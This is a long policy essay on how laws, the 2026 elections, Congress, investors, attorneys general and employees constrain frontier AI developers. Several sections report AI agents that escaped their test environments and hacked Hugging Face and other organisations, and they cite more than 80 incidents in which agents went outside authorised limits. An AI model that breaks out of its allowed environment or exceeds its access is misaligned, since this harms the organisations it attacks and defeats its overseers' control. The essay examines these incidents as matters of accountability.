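SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must summarise how they assessed those risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority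 within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own plan. The law requires no outside audit, and it does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

The industry opposed the bill much less this time, and Anthropic endorsed it. Most of the leading developers had already promised to publish plans of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so the law added little to their costs. Anthropic had not been accountable to anyone for following its 2023 policy, but the law made the Seoul promise enforceable, and a large developer that ignores its published plan now risks a penalty in California.

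So the bill that attracted more attention failed, while a weaker one that companies could accept became law. The two outcomes are hardly independent, though, because without the quarrel over SB 1047, Newsom would have had less reason to commission a report or to sign anything a year later. Wiener also fits Culpepper and Lee's description of a reformer who loses before winning. Attention probably made it hard for California to end up with no law, while the companies' objections largely determined the law's contents.

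### New York's law and the attempts to override the states

New York followed a similar path in less time. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047. It prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the sponsors agreed to replace most of it with provisions modelled on SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

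California's example explains much of the final text, because a governor who copies an existing law can tell companies that they will not face conflicting duties, and the companies have already shown that they can accept the terms. Public opinion explains less, since the people who pushed hardest for these laws were few and unusually committed. Hashim reports in *The AI midterms have already begun* that when Bores and Wiener announced they were running for Congress, users of LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long worried about AI, urged one another to donate, and Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day.

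While the states were legislating, the industry's allies in Washington tried to preempt their laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill was more than a thousand pages long, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. Once the clause became known, state attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, as did campaigners for children's online safety. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

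This vote is the best American example of quiet politics failing once people noticed, but many of those who noticed had their own reasons to object. Attorneys general and governors defend their states' powers on most subjects, whatever voters think about AI. The margin also overstates the opposition, because a compromise over the clause had collapsed the night before and its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. The vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI but placed no new duty on developers.

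Republican leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December President Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order went against the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states.

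A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. Bores told Irwin in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* that he was one of the only state legislators, perhaps the only one, to have an AI safety bill signed after Trump threatened to punish states. If he is right, the order may have discouraged other states, although legislatures were also between sessions for part of that time.

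### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, well before most people had heard of OpenAI. The proposal covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. National governments were discussing such models by 2022, but the European Parliament added much fuller duties for their developers after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral. They failed, and negotiators agreed on a text the following month.

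The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document how the model works, help the businesses that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

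These rules are stricter than any in the United States, and they fit Culpepper and Lee's argument fairly well. A bill was already in progress when the public suddenly took an interest, so legislators could add new duties to it. But the effect of attention cannot be separated from the effect of capability in this case, because ChatGPT both made AI famous and showed legislators that a single model could do many jobs that the Commission's draft had treated as separate uses.

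The EU AI Act's rules have taken effect slowly. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine developers until August 2026 and gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. In November 2025, after companies and several governments had complained that the Act would hold back European firms, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The proposal did not change the core duties for general-purpose models.

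Few voters follow the drafting of a code of practice, so one would expect companies to regain influence at this stage. But some of the delay occurred because the Act relies on technical standards that did not yet exist, and the people writing them had trouble agreeing.

### Washington's checks on new models in 2026

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models when the Trump administration began to hold some of them back. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but he postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

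The order Trump signed on 2 June was narrower. It told federal agencies to decide which models count as frontier models and to design a framework for reviewing them, according to Roll Call (2026). Developers could then choose to submit a model up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners". The order did not require a licence or permission to release a model. In the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

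Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the method narrow and the software flaws it exposed minor. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the directive as a reversal of policy. The Commerce Department reviewed the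 models and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The government turned to OpenAI before that review was over. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for the company's new model, GPT-5.6. Only about 20 partners could use it at first. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first such arrangement for an American frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions. The department cleared the model for wide release in early July.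 OpenAI had formally agreed to all this, but probably partly because it feared the same treatment as a competitor that had just lost two products overnight.

For a few weeks, the US government controlled the release of frontier models more tightly than SB 53 or the RAISE Act would allow a state to. Public pressure explains little of this. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports that the June order followed months of argument between administration officials alarmed by the models' hacking abilities and others who wanted to avoid burdening the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* likewise attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks, and reports that officials privately admitted a hands-off approach was no longer workable. Most people could not learn of the restrictions on Anthropic until its models stopped working.

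These events only partly fit the theory of quiet politics. The May delay seems to fit it well, since a few private telephone calls apparently helped to soften an order that hardly any voters knew about. But three weeks later, officials acting just as quietly imposed heavy burdens on a leading developer. They had a security reason of their own and an export-control law they could use without asking Congress. When a government has both, a company's expertise and contacts may protect it less than the theory implies, even when the public is not paying attention.

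The agencies finished the voluntary review framework at the start of August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The June order had already required the framework, so those incidents cannot have prompted it, although they may have affected its contents. Outsiders cannot check, because the White House would not disclose the contents or say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

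By late September, AI developers were getting far more public attention, after more hacking incidents and calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading developers. The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a meeting intended to address Americans' fears about AI. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They were already doing some of this or had already promised to.

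Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning a company can break it without being fined or losing permission to release a model. On the same day, he promised never to limit the technology's growth. The government's response to public fear was therefore much weaker than its response to its own fear of cyberattacks. The accord did say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, and people who wanted a statute soon found that sentence useful.

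### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) accepted the poll result. On the same day, Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

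Both can be right, because a person can call an issue a major factor without choosing a candidate because of it. The 56% can include Democrats who dislike data centres but would have voted for the Democrat anyway, and people who also named the economy, health care and Iran as major factors. Just before the election, another NBC poll asked for the single most important issue facing the country, and only 3% chose AI data centres. To find out whether AI decided votes, a pollster would have to identify people who would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home, which this kind of exit poll does not do.

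The wording also doesn't specify what the 56% were worried about. Reason interprets the answer as being about data centres and argues that voters oppose them mainly because of electricity prices. If so, some of the 56% were worried about the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, as they had in pre-election surveys. Such opposition helped local measures against construction pass almost everywhere.

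The results for individual candidates are just as hard to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were boosters. But Republicans were losing for many reasons, and the number means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts. Newsweek also found that the parties were close on AI safety and regulation and differed clearly only on data centres.

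Some evidence points the other way. Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, though it suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, leaving little to distinguish them. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) observes that the two main political funds devoted to AI policy avoided the subject in most of their advertisements, which suggests they did not think it won votes. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories "at least partly" to anxiety about AI and technology, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) makes a similar claim about opposition to data centres in key races. Those judgements are compatible with Hashim's if the effect was real but small, since a small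 effect would have changed few results in such a lopsided election.

Members of both parties nevertheless read the result as a verdict on AI. Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, Trump's first-term press secretary, told Republicans in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer 2026) that they had lost ground on AI safety and urged them to write the September accord into law to win the issue back by 2028. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan 2026) that voters had backed limits on AI and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. She already sponsors a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. In April, hardly any senior congressional aides had expected AI to be among voters' main concerns, so this is a marked change in how Washington talks about the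 subject, even if voters' priorities have moved much less.

The president can still veto any bill the new Congress passes. When Hashim wrote, the Democrats looked likely to end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. On those numbers, they could pass an ordinary bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans, because opponents can block most legislation unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With everyone voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

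To pass over a veto, a bill therefore needs substantial Republican support. A law that made the accord's audits and board committees mandatory might get it, since Trump has signed the accord and Spicer has given Republicans a partisan reason to go further. A requirement to report incidents, like SB 53's, is also plausible. Hashim expects Congress to go further and pass tough safety standards in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and less preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. He also considers strict liability for developers or a halt to data-centre construction possible. Those last two would divide the parties far more sharply, and 11 Republican senators seem unlikely to defy a president of their own party for either.

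The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against preemption shows that Republicans will sometimes reject what AI companies want, but they were protecting the states from the federal government, which comes more easily to them than creating a federal regulator. Congress rarely overrides vetoes in any case. In Trump's first term it overrode only one of his ten, on the annual defence bill. That precedent suggests that an AI law would have a better chance if it were attached to a defence or spending bill that the president needs.

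Hashim does not think it will come to an override. He thinks the defeat may lead Trump to blame the advisers who opposed regulation, and that the companies will soften their opposition to stay on good terms with Congress. By the summer, according to Axios, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already gone further and called for federal or international rules. Amodei has since published a plan for legislation. If a law passes in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether public attention forced it on the companies or Congress passed what they were willing to accept. The best clue will be whether the law includes any provisions the companies opposed.

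In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want AI legislation to prepare for the months just after the midterms and to finish before the next primaries. This resembles Culpepper and Lee's account of how reformers succeed, except that the date of an election, unlike that of a scandal, is known in advance, so the companies could prepare for it too.

If AI did not decide many votes, people voting mostly about prices, health care or Trump made strong AI laws more likely by replacing legislators who were unlikely to regulate AI with ones who are more likely to. The election therefore also complicates the theory, because it suggests that a party's interests and general popularity can change the rules for an industry even where public attention to that industry would not have been enough.

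### Declarations abroad

Outside the United States and the EU, public attention has so far led to more voluntary commitments than laws. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another to serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

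The need for consent can explain why the Paris Call is so weak, even though it came after months of alarming news and so did not lack attention. A legislature can bind a company without its consent, but an international declaration applies only to those who sign it, and each government or company can hold out for wording that requires little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised outside audits in the White House accord, so it is unclear whether the Paris Call requires either company to do anything it would not have done anyway.

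Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot make rules, and a framework would bind only the governments that accepted it. The two that matter most, the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. But Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump explaining why he did not want to go much further: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

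In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature an international convention on AI that binds the states that ratify it. The public took little interest while diplomats negotiated the convention, and many ChatGPT users have probably never heard of it. The diplomats gave each state much freedom in how to apply the treaty to private companies, which made it easier for governments to accept but less of a constraint on frontier developers.

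Public alarm has occasionally helped to produce a strict treaty quickly. In May 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. But governments had already agreed a framework convention two months before the discovery became public, and DuPont, the largest American producer, had come to support international limits in 1986. On AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres is still asking for a framework, to be written within a year, and the US government, which hosts most of the leading developers, sees restraint as a threat to its lead.

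## Who can make a developer answer for its conduct

Governments have written few binding rules for frontier developers, but several bodies that long predate AI can question these companies. In the United States, Congress can investigate a developer, shareholders can sue it, and state attorneys general can demand its internal records. They differ in how much they can learn and what they can do if a developer's answers are unsatisfactory. Employees have no formal power over the company, but they often have the information the others are seeking.

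| Who asks | Legal power | What they can learn | What they can impose | How public attention affects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress in the minority | None | What the company chooses to send | Bad publicity | It is almost their only influence |
| Congressional committees | Subpoenas for documents and sworn testimony | Most things relevant to possible laws | Contempt proceedings | It helps chairs choose subjects |
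| Shareholders | Votes, and lawsuits over false statements | What the company must disclose to sell shares | Damages | Bad news lowers the share price, which makes suing worthwhile |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas, and supervision of charities | Internal records | Settlements, or penalties and orders through a court | Most are elected, and many cases start with news reports |
| Courts | Orders to hand over evidence | Whatever bears on the case | Damages and injunctions | Little effect on judges, more on who sues |
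| Employees | Some protection from retaliation | What happens inside | Nothing directly | It gets them heard |

### Letters from Congress

On 10 August 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about an incident the month before, when OpenAI agents that should have had no internet access got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, organised the letter, and his office published it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The members asked OpenAI to answer 23 questions by 24 August, including when the agents had reached the internet, whether anyone had warned the company, and how often in the past year its models had acted outside their authorised limits. They also asked OpenAI to publish the logs. Casar's office sent a similar letter to Anthropic, whose models had hacked other organisations during tests.

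The companies were free to ignore both letters because members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The Democrats therefore sent a third letter, asking the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Johnson had met Altman in June and called it a very good, productive meeting.

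Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late. Neither published its logs, and Casar called both replies insufficient. OpenAI mostly referred him to a conference talk, its own report of 26 August and outside investigators' findings. According to Casar (2026), OpenAI did not say how many times its models had accessed the internet without permission, how it had classified the models under its own safety framework, or which government agencies, if any, it had informed. Anthropic dated the earliest of its three incidents to April, about three months before it noticed. But Casar complained that Anthropic also had not said how often its models had left their authorised environment in the past year, or whether it had told anyone.

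Casar is not a neutral judge of these replies, and some of his questions were hard to answer honestly. For example, he asked both companies to commit to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence. But his question about the number of past incidents was fair, and a company could have answered it. He set a new deadline of 15 September, which he had no more power to enforce than the first.

The letters may have had some effect, since OpenAI published its main report two days after the deadline, but journalists and state officials were pressing it at the same time, so the members' influence is hard to tell. Other members of Congress also wrote. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, complained about reported limits on outside auditing, and Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports letters from members of a homeland security subcommittee. In the House, the Republican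 Andy Ogles joined the Democrat Delia Ramirez in requesting a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Briefings are usually private and not under oath, and Republicans could have pressed instead for a hearing with sworn witnesses.

On 3 January 2027 the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and gain the power to subpoena. Casar, who could only request the logs, sits on the House oversight committee, which will then be able to demand them. Committees rarely need to issue a subpoena, because a company that knows one may follow has a reason to negotiate. As with legislation, an election fought mostly over other issues has left developers more exposed to congressional investigation.

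A company can still defy a subpoena. The House or Senate can then hold it in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump and may decline. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified-advertising website that carried many advertisements for prostitution. Backpage refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and a judge ordered the company to comply in August 2016. The subcommittee's report, published the following January, showed that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that the people advertised were children and then published the advertisements. The company closed its adult section almost at once. The process took fifteen months from subpoena to report, more than half of a two-year Congress.

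It is also unclear how much time committees will spend on frontier developers. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of what lawmakers say they will investigate. In late November its newest entries all concerned Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Committees have limited staff and hearing days, so investigating a scandal at one technology company can keep them from investigating another.

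### Investors and securities law

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A company doing this must give the Securities and Exchange Commission a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and the commission's staff can question it before the sale. Lying in the statement is a crime. If the final statement is false or omits something important, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale are also liable unless they can show that they checked it carefully.

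Anthropic's safety policy now has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, basing that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The same month, the evaluator METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. The threat of lawsuits may have made Anthropic franker in the filing than in the August report, though METR's criticism or three more months of progress could also explain the difference. US statutory law protects many corporate predictions from investors' lawsuits, but this protection does not cover a company's first public sale of shares.

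Securities law, however, exists to protect people who buy shares, so a company has to disclose a danger to other people only if it could also cost its investors money. Damages for a false registration statement depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price at which the company sold them. If a developer conceals a serious safety failure and its shares keep rising, its investors have little to sue for. Publicity therefore matters directly, because the failure will lower the share price only if investors learn of it and care about it.

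Shareholders can usually also discipline a company by replacing its directors, but Anthropic's shareholders will have little power to do so. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. The founders lose control only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

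The case for this structure is that investors might otherwise force the company to release models sooner or spend less on safety. That worry is serious because most people buy shares to make money, whereas the trustees own none. But the structure also shields the founders from investors if the founders become reckless. The trust could then use its board majority against them, and it has no end date, though the company can amend the trust's powers. It is hard to predict whether the trust would act, because the public has no say over the trustees and few ways to question them.

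Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If they fail to do so, Delaware law allows shareholders to sue them. In a listed company, shareholders need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit. People harmed by the company's models cannot bring one unless they also own enough shares.

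OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York served the company with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states on 12 June 2026, days after its preliminary filing. The states were investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI told Condon, an Associated Press reporter, that it would respond constructively. A company selling shares must tell investors about important legal proceedings, so such an investigation can also affect what they will pay.

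### State attorneys general and the courts

OpenAI is unusually exposed to state attorneys general because it began as a charity. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2024 the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review after news that OpenAI planned to become an ordinary business, a change that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the company. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and a year later they let a revised version proceed in return for commitments from OpenAI.

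The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI thus had to inform Bonta and Jennings, answer their questions and risk a lawsuit if they were dissatisfied. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

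Public attention helped start this process and choose some of its subjects. Seven weeks before the agreement, after well-publicised deaths of ChatGPT users, both officials warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The agreement's promise about teenagers is only that OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce the risks to them. Its precise terms cover voting rights and notice periods, which few people outside the negotiation followed. The officials had leverage mainly because OpenAI wanted them not to object. They have no such leverage over Anthropic or Google, which were never charities.

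Private lawsuits can reveal information that the officials lacked. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and much of what it obtains may become public at trial. Elon Musk's suit against Altman went to trial in spring 2026. In May, more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement because of evidence emerging from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

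The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, argued that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for the incident because the commitments covered such decisions about testing and supervising models. But the arrangement had not prevented the attack, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company, so managers could not have disclosed it at a quarterly meeting before then. Delaware has since served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

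Attorneys general can also use consumer-protection laws, which apply to any business. On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), sent a letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and stop testing its models on advanced hacking. They based their account of the incident on press reports and the companies' own publications, so reporters had already done much of the investigating. The letter was not an order, but a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. On 20 August, Alabama followed with a subpoena under its law on deceptive trade practices.

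California opened its own investigation in September, issued a subpoena and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Casar had asked for much the same number in August and did not get it. He and the state may have defined these incidents differently, and OpenAI had more time to search its records before answering the state. Even so, the difference is the clearest sign in this episode that a company tells more to an official who can compel it to answer.

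California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It relies on a general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. The ban allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count more violations than that, but the state's other demands matter more. It wants a judge to order the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works.

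In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major developer has found. The incident was unusually large, which is a good reason to begin with OpenAI. But attorneys general choose whom to pursue, and most have to win elections, so they may neglect a less famous company with similar faults. Federal officials may investigate more companies. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was about to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

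SB 53 gives outsiders a standard to judge a developer by, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said those safeguards did not apply because the model could not act independently for long periods. The group could publicise its complaint but could not seek penalties itself.

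The European Union has given most of these powers to one body, the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models, order it to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it, including for misleading answers. It can act without a triggering event such as a charity's restructuring or a famous hack. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little record to judge them by.

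### Employees

Most of these bodies depend on company insiders to tell them where to look. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, so the company heads who called for a slowdown in September had reason to listen to the signatories. That summer's hacking incidents also gave the company heads reason for concern, so the letter may have made little difference.

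Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that public attention to AI risk surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

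Neither company had to give a fuller answer than that. Outsiders can check whether a particular test took place more easily than whether a culture is broken. Robinson could be the more useful witness, because the person in charge of a safety report is likely to know what it left out. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, but those who leave can no longer see what happens there or object to it.

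The law protects some disclosures by current employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Protecting reports of danger is important because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. But the act does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, and it does not cover contractors or most other staff.

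Employees who report wrongdoing gain further protection when their company sells shares to the public. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so Anthropic's staff will gain a right they lacked while the company was private. People who give the Securities and Exchange Commission original information can also receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in a large case. As with shareholders' lawsuits, this protection and reward apply to a safety problem only if it is also a problem for investors. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

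Contracts can stop people from saying things the law would otherwise allow them to say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists reported this, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company released former employees from the terms, although no regulator had ordered it to do so.

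Investigators can frighten employees as well. In August, fifteen attorneys general, including Alabama's, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it protect whistleblowers. Seventeen days later, the Alabama attorney general's office ordered the company to name every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names would help the state find witnesses, but employees may now keep quiet about safety concerns, or avoid putting them in writing, to stay off such a list.

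### Whether hearings are theatre

Sceptics of congressional hearings say that members make speeches, executives apologise and nothing follows. Altman's testimony on AI is a good example. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, and several senators were delighted to hear a company ask for regulation. Congress passed no licensing law, and the testimony did not bind Altman to that position. By June 2026, Stanciuc reports, he was telling Congress to fund testing rather than require approval of models.

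Some hearings have had quick consequences. John Stumpf, the head of Wells Fargo, appeared before the Senate in September 2016, after the bank's employees opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. Senators of both parties attacked him for blaming junior staff. A week later the board cancelled about $41 million of his stock awards, and he resigned within a month of the hearing. Authorities had already fined the bank $185 million, so the senators did not have to prove wrongdoing and could concentrate on who should be held responsible.

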